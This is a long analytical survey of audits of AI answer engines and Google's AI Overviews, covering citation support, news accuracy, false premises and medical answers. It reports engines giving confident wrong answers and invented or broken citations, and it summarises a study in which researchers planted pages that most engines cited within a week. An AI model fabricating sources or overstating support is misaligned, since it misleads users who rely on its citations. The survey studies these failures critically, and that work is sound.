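The top two are effectively tied either way. A better search tool and a reasoning model each raised the score by about six points, but using both brought no further gain. A shopping query for a laptop that met several requirements suggests why. Tavily returned pages that each dealt with only one requirement. The simpler model used those pages as they were, while the reasoning model identified the gap and searched again. Gensee's first results already covered all the requirements.

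One of the researchers, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, the company behind Gensee. This doesn't show that the scores are biased, but Gensee leads GPT-4o for third place by only about 0.3 points, and the order reverses if the five query types count equally. Outsiders can check some of the work because the *SourceBench* code and a fixed set of queries are public. For the official leaderboard, the team itself grades every entry on hidden queries. This makes it harder to tune a system to the test, but it also means that a team with a commercial connection to one of the competitors produces the official ranking.

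### Machine-written, barely used and planted pages

None of the eight scores directly measures whether a person wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could retrieve. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 7.3%. The paper's text describes the environment as the worst topic, but its figures are highest for health, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11.1%. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half of them human-written, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If those articles were machine-written, the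 true share of AI-generated pages among the citations is probably higher than 16%. AI-generated text isn't necessarily wrong, and some of it was on government sites, to which *SourceBench* automatically gives full marks for domain authority. Citations of sites such as factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, are more worrying, because the engine is then supporting one AI answer with another.

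An average over cited pages also assumes that each page matters equally to the answer. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, tested this on a subset of 11,000 real Google queries by splitting answers into atomic claims, estimating how strongly each cited page supported them, and comparing each page with the average for its answer. In AI Overviews, pages from forums and social media were 22 percentage points below average, while Wikipedia pages were 5 points above. A Reddit thread in the list of sources may therefore have contributed very little to the text. Short pages also seemed badly neglected, largely because the method took the best-matching passage on each page, which gave long pages more chances to match. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers averaged over passages instead. For GPT-4o-mini with web search, the use of cited pages was most uneven on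 music and least uneven on technology. An engine may be right to take more from an encyclopedia than from a forum, and the researchers did not judge which pages deserved more weight.

A page can also exist mainly to be cited. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published material about a concept they had invented, and 8 of 10 answer engines cited it within seven days. The effect was much weaker for opinions on already widely discussed subjects, presumably because the new material had to compete with many other pages. The danger is therefore greatest for obscure or new subjects, where readers are also least likely to notice that something is wrong. Checking the citation wouldn't help much, because the page would support the answer.

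## News questions: three audits of chatbots and search tools

Readers often can't tell from memory that an answer about the news is wrong, because the information is new to them. Three audits of how answer engines handle news produced results that seem to conflict. In a test from March 2025, eight engines gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they graded for a report in October 2025. In February 2026, four of the six engines in a third audit correctly answered over 90% of questions about the day's news. The engines probably improved over that year, but the researchers also set very different tasks.

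### Finding a known article

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar ran the March 2025 test at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and described it in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and chose a passage from each by hand. They gave every passage to each of eight engines and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The engines were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3.

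The researchers used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. This makes the engines' failures hard to excuse, but Google succeeded every time by design, so the test does not measure how often Google would fail on passages chosen at random.

Fortune (2025) reports that engines rarely admitted uncertainty. The Lowdown Blog's *AI Incorrectly Cites Sources In 60% of Searches, Reinforces Accuracy Concerns* (2025) gives error rates of 37% for Perplexity, 67% for ChatGPT Search (134 of 200 queries) and 94% for Grok 3.

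A single error rate doesn't show how often an engine declined to answer. TechSpot reports that one engine answered only 96 of its 200 queries, getting 16 completely right, 14 partly right and 66 completely wrong. The completely wrong answers made up 69% of the answers it gave, but only 33% of all queries. The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered slightly more queries correctly than Perplexity and Grok 2 but also had higher error rates, possibly because they attempted more of the queries they couldn't answer. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar found that paid versions gave more confident wrong answers, which is worse for a reader than a refusal.

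According to TechStory, more than half of the citations from Gemini and Grok 3 were invented or broken links, including 154 of 200 for Grok 3. Some of Grok 3's errors may therefore be dead links attached to articles it had identified correctly. Other engines linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. A faithful copy still supports the statement, so the reader loses little, but the publisher doesn't get the visit.

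Some of the 20 publishers block AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may read a site. This complicates the comparison, because an engine that follows the file may be unable to find the article, in which case its best response is to decline to answer. Perplexity's free version identified all ten passages from *National Geographic*, which blocks its crawler and charges for access. It may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere, so a high score on this test does not only reflect good search.

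The task is also unusual. Someone might paste a quotation into a chatbot to find its source, but most people who want news ask a question.

### Answering an open question

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For this study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. These were ordinary questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

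The broadcasters collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 of them without being told which engine had written each one. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and for value judgements wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect, such as misleading the reader about a fact.

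By that standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common cause, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. These are the shares of each engine's answers with significant problems, with the last two columns calculated from the report's counts:

| Engine | Any problem (%) | Sourcing (%) | Accuracy, leaving out quotations (%) | Context (%) |
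|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |

Gemini looks far worse than the others, almost entirely because of its sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant sourcing problems drops from 31% to 18%. Gemini had the lowest share of answers with significant accuracy problems, but not once the journalists' grades for direct quotations were included.

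Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made attributions, such as "according to RTVE" (the Spanish broadcaster), that the reader couldn't verify. The prompts probably encouraged this, because every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied only by naming the outlet. Few users write such a request, so Gemini's sourcing may be somewhat better in normal use.

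The type of question also mattered. Only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% for the number of people killed in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The World Cup and earthquake questions both ask for a number, but the death toll kept changing, and articles with earlier figures stayed online. For news, "factual lookup" is therefore too broad a category unless it separates settled facts from changing ones. Answers can get even a simple fact wrong soon after it changes. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

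Some of the worst answers were wrong even though every number in them was real. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. In the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29. They found an effect in 25 of those, which is 86% rather than the 11% implied by the answer.

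The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four products six months earlier. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in the first study to 37% of 237 in the second, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. But the broadcasters had to set the later questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which engines handle worst. The product versions also changed. It is therefore unclear how much the engines themselves improved.

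The biggest weakness of the EBU design is that its results depend entirely on the graders' judgement, and the report gives no figure for how often two journalists grading the same answer agreed. Staff checked every significant problem that a journalist flagged, but the report describes no equally thorough check of the answers that passed, so missed problems were more likely than false alarms to remain in the results.

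The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome. They were grading how engines handled their own journalism, and they use the results to argue for more control over their content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the engines' names makes it harder to favour one company, but it doesn't prevent a general bias against AI.

The report includes no replies from the four companies, although Reuters asked them for comment, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. It cites research in which OpenAI's researchers argue that models sound confident because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. That fits the audit's results, in which the engines declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, counting the extra ones that some broadcasters added.

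The EBU wants to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures the following July. Those figures describe products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

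### Choosing an option about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer models on fresher stories. On each of the 14 days from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service. One question was what stage of bowel cancer the actor James Van Der Beek had when doctors first detected it (stage three). Six models with web search answered all 2,100 questions, for 12,600 answers.

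The last two columns below come from a separate test with false premises, which left out two of the models.

| Model | All six languages (%) | Hindi (%) | False premise: correct option (%) | False premise: flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | N/A | N/A |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 82.0 | 46 | 78 |
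| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | N/A | N/A |

Scores above 90% on stories a few hours old are impressive, but the multiple-choice format helps a lot. With web search switched off, the models got 51–61% of the English questions right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Suzgun and colleagues also ran the questions from one day in April with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, as graded by three LLM judges, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The 71% figure is a better guide to the accuracy a user would get.

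Another problem is that the answer key counts whatever the BBC article says as correct. One question asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl, "according to the report", without naming the report. The BBC article gave 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, a figure it had found in other outlets, and mentioned that some sources gave 128.2 million, based on Nielsen ratings. If Nielsen is right, both the model and the answer key were wrong. The test therefore measures agreement with one article, which is usually but not always the same as factual accuracy.

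About 9% of the 1,497 errors that the researchers classified were formatting failures unrelated to the news. GPT-5, for example, correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but submitted A. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also scored highest on them, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little. The researchers sent the questions through the companies' APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

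Suzgun and colleagues recorded which sites the models cited but didn't check whether the pages supported the answers. Links were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, yet Gemini 3 Pro was right more often. GPT-5 and Claude almost never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. The BBC blocks many AI crawlers, so the difference may reflect which companies obey the block as much as how well their search works.

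### Why accuracy fell in Hindi

In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), every model was least accurate in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. When GPT-4o mini is excluded, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages.

The researchers blame search, because the models read and wrote Hindi well. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, but GPT-5 found an English-language industry site instead and answered 10%. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, with only 3.1% of citations.

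The test without web search is better evidence for this explanation. GPT-5 answered around 60% of the Hindi questions without searching, so they weren't unusually hard to guess. Search added only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English.

Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more stories on local affairs, transport and education, subjects on which the models did worse in every language. The researchers also sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the search results towards English pages, so a user in Delhi might get better answers.

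### Resisting a false premise

People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in each of 100 English-language questions and added a sixth option, such as "None of the above". One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil-rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's name, cited pages about him, and didn't mention that he was alive.

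The four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days, but their accuracy dropped sharply on questions with a false premise. Grok 4 scored 70% on these, and GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing.

For an ordinary user, the share of false premises that a model flagged is probably more informative than its score, because in a conversation the user would see the warning even if the model would have chosen the wrong option on the test. Claude flagged 78 of the 100 false premises but chose the correct option only 46 times, so in at least 32 cases it spotted the mistake and still chose a wrong option.

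The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as correct. In one place, a model can earn the point by either rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, but a chart caption equates a correct answer with abstaining. The researchers attribute Grok's lead to good search, which often found the right facts even when the model overlooked the false premise. That explanation works only if finding the facts can earn the point. Their statement that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64% of the time could also mislead, because 64% is the share it failed to flag. The same calculation gives 41% for Grok, which still chose the correct option in 70% of cases.

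A test in August 2026 by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had a much more encouraging result. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the false premise, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

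Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the premises were also easier to check. A widely spread propaganda story has usually attracted corrections that a search can find, but nobody had written corrections for the small changes that Suzgun and colleagues invented. Both kinds of question assume a fact, so it is much clearer that the engine should correct the user than it is for DeepTRACE's leading questions, many of which assume an opinion.

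### Which results can be compared

The four tasks reward different things:

| Task | What counts as success | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known article (Tow Center) | Correct details of the article and a correct link | Whether the engine can answer a question about the news |
| Answer an open question (EBU and BBC) | No significant problem on any criterion | Problems the journalist overlooked |
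| Choose an option (Suzgun and colleagues) | The option that matches the BBC article | Unsupported statements and missing context |
| Resist a false premise (Suzgun and colleagues) | The option marked correct, usually a refusal to accept the premise | A warning followed by the wrong letter |

How ChatGPT's answer about extreme weather is judged depends on the task. The journalists could fail it for being misleading, but "25" would have earned full marks on a multiple-choice question about how many events climate change had intensified.

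Comparisons between engines are safest within one audit, where all the engines were asked the same questions. The two formats that Suzgun and colleagues tested on the same day are also comparable, because only the answer options changed. Their ordinary and false-premise questions differ in content and in the number of options, but these differences can hardly explain GPT-5's fall to 19%. Their scores for different languages are comparable, with some allowance for differences in the mix of topics.

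In the EBU's results, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. These differences don't rank languages, because each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers and used its own journalists, who may have been stricter or more lenient than others. The EBU also warns against reading the results as a ranking.

Comparing results across audits doesn't reliably show even whether a tool got better or worse. Grok was 94% wrong in the Tow Center test and 95% right in February 2026, but the later test used a newer model and didn't require a working link to a particular article. Gemini ranked last in the EBU study and first in the multiple-choice test, which didn't penalize poor sourcing. Gemini had already done well on accuracy in the EBU study, so this is less of a reversal than it seems.

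The audits are probably most comparable on accuracy on open questions. About 20% of answers in the EBU study had a significant accuracy problem, while the newer models in the later audit got roughly 29% of questions wrong without answer options. This difference doesn't show that engines became less accurate, because the EBU asked about major stories that had been in the news for weeks or months, while Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail from an article published that day. To find out whether engines have improved, somebody would have to put the EBU's questions to current engines and have journalists grade the answers by the same rules.

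## Google's AI Overviews on trending searches and medical questions

Three studies from 2026 checked Google's AI Overviews against the pages they cite and found support for 89%, 67% and 47% of the text. The results differ partly because the studies used different questions and partly because the researchers counted support differently.

### Which searches get an overview

Google decides for each search whether to show an overview, so any support rate describes only the searches that got one. Xu and Iqbal studied which searches those are. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected the searches that Google Trends listed as popular or rising in the United States. They entered each one in a fresh browser with no history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview.

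The wording of the search made a large difference:

| Search | Share with an overview (%) |
|---|---|
| Starts with "how" | 84.3 |
| Starts with "why" | 73.4 |
| Starts with "when" | 72.6 |
| Starts with "where" | 65.5 |
| Starts with "what" | 60.6 |
| Starts with "who" | 47.9 |
| Starts with "did" | 39.8 |
| All questions | 64.7 |
| Not phrased as a question | 9.5 |

Xu and Iqbal conclude that open-ended questions trigger overviews more reliably than lookups. The results for "how" and "who" questions fit this conclusion. But "when" and "where" questions, which usually ask for a single fact, got overviews more often than "what" questions. Among searches not phrased as questions, the share with overviews rose with length, from 3.4% for two words to 38.7% for six or more.

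Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) test the effect of wording more cleanly in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. In December 2025 they put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. One set contained 1,000 real Google questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and another reduced such questions to keywords ("first cell phone call"). Google showed an overview for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. Phrasing alone therefore seems to account for about ten percentage points, much less than the 55-point gap in the trending searches. Most of that gap probably reflects differences in what people want. For example, someone who types the name of a football team may want the score or the club's website.

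Google showed an overview for 51.5% of 5,000 queries typical of real users. Queries for information got one significantly more often than queries for a particular website or a purchase. Across the other query sets, the share ranged from 17.4% for Amazon shopping keywords to 94.6% for explanations requested on Reddit.

Only 7.5% of the trending political searches got an overview. Xu and Iqbal suspect that Google limits overviews on sensitive subjects, but the subject alone can't explain the low rate. When Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress and each recent runner-up was known for, 93.8% of the questions got an overview. Google also showed overviews for debate questions, which are sensitive too, and a third of these overviews opened by taking a side.

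Freshness may explain more of it. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 4.8% of searches that had been trending for up to five days and 12.7% of those trending for longer. Caution about fresh news seems wise. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, reported that result.

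### Splitting overviews into claims

Xu and Iqbal used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each overview into atomic claims. For example, one overview gave the dates, city and two main venues of the 2026 NFL Draft in a single sentence. The model split this into one claim about the dates and city and another about the venues, naming the event in both so that each could stand alone. It also removed headings and duplicate facts.

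The model also missed some facts. The same overview listed ESPN among the broadcasters of the draft, but none of the 13 extracted claims included that fact. Two annotators checked 100 overviews and found that the model had captured about 83% of the facts. The omissions bias the result only if the missing claims had more or less support than the extracted ones, which is unknown.

Grok then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, and chose one of five labels:

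| Label | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same fact | 84.6 |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length of the show | 4.4 |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4 |
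| Incorrect | Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7 |
| Omitted | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, with no mention of AXS | 7.0 |

Of the 98,020 claims, 89.0% were clear or vague, which Xu and Iqbal count as consistent with the sources. The cited pages contradicted the claim or one another for 4.1%, and the pages the researchers could read did not address the remaining 7.0%.

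Including the vague claims is generous. No cited page gives an end time for the 2026 Oscars, so a strict annotator applying the attribution test would probably fail that claim. Counting only the clear claims gives 84.6%.

The error could also run in the opposite direction, because the researchers did not read social media and video pages, which made up 14% of the citations. They calculate that the inconsistent share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3% if these pages supported every omitted or incorrect claim in the overviews that cited them. This overstates the possible drop, because if a readable page contradicts a claim, a YouTube video that supports it only changes the label from "incorrect" to "ambiguous", which still counts as inconsistent. If the unread pages supported only the omitted claims, the share would be about 6.7%.

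The 89.0% figure counts a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supports it, so it is not citation recall. The median overview cited eight pages, and a reader who opens only the link beside a sentence may not find the evidence there. Overviews contained about 13 claims each, and only 41.9% had support for all of them.

### Support by topic

Support was highest for health (94.8%), politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%). It was lowest for climate, at 48.2%, but that figure is a poor measure of the overviews. Most of these searches concerned the weather, and Google took temperatures and rain forecasts from live data. The researchers saved the cited weather pages later, often by hours or days, when the numbers had changed. School closures caused the same problem in the jobs and education category. The other 18 topics, without such live queries, all fall between 85.9% and 94.8%.

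Xu and Iqbal suggest that Google may apply stricter standards to subjects where errors can do harm. However, the result for health rests on only 74 overviews. Reputable health pages are also plentiful, so an engine might do well on health topics without special rules.

The figures by topic fit poorly with the paper's claim that source quality and support are largely independent, and the paper gives no correlation for that claim. Xu and Iqbal scored the credibility of cited websites from 0 to 1, using combined ratings from experts and the public. The five topics with the highest support are all among the six whose cited sites scored highest. Technology and shopping had lower support and less credible sources. Better sources and better support do seem to occur together on some subjects, although the two could still be independent within each topic, because these figures are averages over many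 overviews.

The overview for a given search also changes from day to day. When the same search appeared on different days, Google either showed an overview both times or showed none in 96% of comparisons. When it showed one both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%.

### Medical questions and physicians' rubrics

Earlier medical audits covered narrower subjects or other products. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of the overviews contained medical safeguards. In a third of cases, the overview was inconsistent with the featured snippet, a short answer that Google shows on the same results page.

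SourceCheckup, an automated test from 2025, compared language models' medical statements with the sources they cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve pages. Xu and Iqbal cite the test as finding that 50–90% of statements lacked full support. That range would be less alarming if it counted whole answers, because a single unsupported claim keeps an answer from being fully supported. In their own study, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim.

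In the largest medical test of AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, between September 16 and 18, 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4%, compared with 26.6% of Xu and Iqbal's trending health searches. The HealthBench questions are much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words, and some combine several messages from one conversation.

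Physicians had written a scoring rubric for each question. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply the rubrics to the overviews.

The researchers also grouped HealthBench's themes into three risk levels of their own. High risk covered emergency referrals and questions that need a sufficiently detailed answer. Medium risk covered questions where the evidence is uncertain or the answer must suit the reader's expertise. The remaining themes, such as incomplete questions and advice that depends on local conditions, were low risk. Because the levels apply to whole themes, an individual "low-risk" question may still concern something dangerous.

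### How the medical study measured support

Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and checked its citations with HallOumi, an open model built to verify text against documents. They gave the model only the pages cited for that statement. A statement passed if those pages supported at least half of its factual sentences.

The 24,060 statements divided as follows:

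| Kind of statement | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8 |
| Cited but not supported | 6,440 | 26.8 |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8 |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8 |
| No support found, but a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9 |

The published 47.1% is the first row divided by the sum of the first two. Citation recall would also count factual statements without a citation in the denominator, which lowers the figure to about 33%. Leaving out the last row probably inflates the result, because a statement that cites an unreadable page is excluded only when the other pages it cites fail to support it.

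One unsupported answer was to a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but no cited page contained that instruction.

HallOumi was stricter than people. Two coders judged 100 statements between them and found 67 supported, while HallOumi found 54. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). The researchers used these rates to correct the result:

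$$\text{corrected support} = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

The corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

Support was similar for low-risk (45.0%), medium-risk (48.9%) and high-risk (46.4%) questions. The share of overviews with no citations varied more, from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 17.6% for high-risk ones. Much of this gap seems to come from long questions, since the shares were 4.3% and 7.5% among single messages of 44 words or fewer.

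### Were the medical answers any good?

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content caused 89% of the lost accuracy points, and the rubrics were written for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer than overviews. The accuracy score therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the medical content was wrong.

The errors that physicians had specifically warned against are more worrying. Of the 2,065 overviews whose rubric listed such an error, 22.2% contained at least one. That is about 13% of all graded overviews, though others may have contained mistakes that no rubric listed. A general check for factual errors had a much higher pass rate, 93.4%, but 28% of the overviews that passed it still made an error listed elsewhere in their rubric. On the emergency-referral questions, 94.9% of overviews sent the user to care with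 appropriate urgency, while about 21 of 413 did not.

How well the cited pages supported an overview's statements was almost unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its training than on the pages, that Google may look for pages after the model has written the answer, or that the pages may be out of date.

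However, measurement error could hide a modest relation, because the study scored only about four cited statements per overview and used a model that disagreed with people on 19 of 100. Among the shorter questions, the correlation rose to only 0.06. A weak relation is also less surprising because a well-supported overview loses points if it omits half of what a physician would mention.

The medical study and Xu and Iqbal seem to contradict each other on source quality. Agnoli and colleagues found that pages cited in overviews scored lower than Google's top five ordinary results on four of six criteria, such as having a credentialed author or reviewer. Overviews cited WebMD and Healthline more often, and the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often. Xu and Iqbal found cited websites more credible than the ordinary results, with a mean score of 0.73 against 0.61.

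The comparison groups explain some of this. Xu and Iqbal used the whole first page of results, where about 41% of the links led to user-generated content such as social media posts. That is an easier baseline to beat than the medical study's, which was the top five non-video results for a health question. The differences in the medical study were also small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

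### Short factual questions

The 67% comes from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building models like HallOumi. It tested AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the company used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. From early 2026, when the overviews ran on Gemini 3, Oumi analysed 1,609 overviews containing 4,876 claims. About 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, and the sources supported 67% of the claims. Only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

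Many links in AI Overviews lead to a highlighted passage on the page. Oumi kept only overviews in which it could find such a passage for every citation, and it checked claims against those passages alone. A claim therefore failed if its evidence was in the next paragraph. Webb acknowledges that Google may use text outside the highlighted passages.

Oumi also compared Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on 158 questions. The share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions that could be due to chance. The share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Longer overviews with Gemini 3 could explain part of that fall, because each extra claim might lack support. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Webb gives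 those figures as shares of all overviews, which means the share among correct overviews rose from about 42% to 60%.

The SimpleQA error rate does not carry over to ordinary searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, multiplies it by five trillion searches a year, assumes an overview on half of them, and gets more than 600 million wrong answers a day. But SimpleQA consists of challenging questions, and a Google spokesperson objected that they don't represent what people search for. This is a fair objection to the extrapolation but a weaker defence of the citations, because a cited page should support the claim whether or not the question is typical.

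### Why the support rates differ

The three studies differ in nearly every choice that affects the result:

| | Xu and Iqbal | Webb (Oumi) | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Difficult factual questions | Long health questions |
| Period | March–April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit | Atomic claim, about 13 per overview | Claim, about 3 per overview | Paragraph or bullet point |
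| Text checked | All cited pages | Highlighted passages | Pages cited at that statement |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Support (%) | 89.0 | 67 | 47.1, or 56.7 corrected |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Xu and Iqbal's queries were much simpler, but Agnoli and colleagues' own data limit how much of the gap this can explain. Support was 49.9% for their shorter single-message questions and 52.2% for their least complex ones, only a few points above the average. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, since Xu and Iqbal found 94.8% support for health overviews, higher than for any other topic.

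The type of content may matter more. Xu and Iqbal told their model to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations, so it should have skipped a sentence like "keep the child awake". The medical study included such sentences, which are common in health answers. Trending health searches may also be about news more often than about symptoms.

The amount of text available to the verifier probably matters a great deal too. Xu and Iqbal's method can find the evidence on any cited page, whereas in the medical study a page that supported the claim didn't count if it was attached to the next bullet point. Oumi's highlighted passages gave the verifier even less to read. Checking the same claims against the passage, then the full page, then all the cited pages would show how much support each step adds.

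The choice of unit doesn't consistently raise or lower the rate of support. The medical study counted a paragraph as supported if half of its factual sentences were, which should have raised its rate, yet that rate was the lowest of the three. The other two studies found similar rates for whole overviews. All the claims had support in 41.9% of Xu and Iqbal's overviews, and 39% of Oumi's were correct and fully supported. Oumi's overviews had a much lower rate per claim but far fewer claims that could lack support.

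As for the verifiers, the correction for HallOumi's strictness closes about 10 of the 42 points between the highest and lowest rates, and could close up to about 21 at the top of the confidence interval. Agnoli and colleagues describe Oumi's evaluation as using the same model as theirs, but Webb says it used HallOumi++, a newer version that Oumi had not released. The 20-point gap between those two studies therefore can't be put down to the questions alone. (How far any of these verifiers deserves trust is a separate problem.)

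The published results can't separate these effects, because the studies differed in their queries, unit, text and verifier. Google may also have changed the model behind the overviews between spring and September. Xu and Iqbal have released their code and data, as have Agnoli and colleagues, so someone could run each method on the other study's saved overviews. If Xu and Iqbal's method gave a result close to 89% for the medical overviews, measurement would explain most of the gap. A result nearer 57% would point to the questions or the newer version of the product.

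## Real conversations: what users prefer and what the sources support

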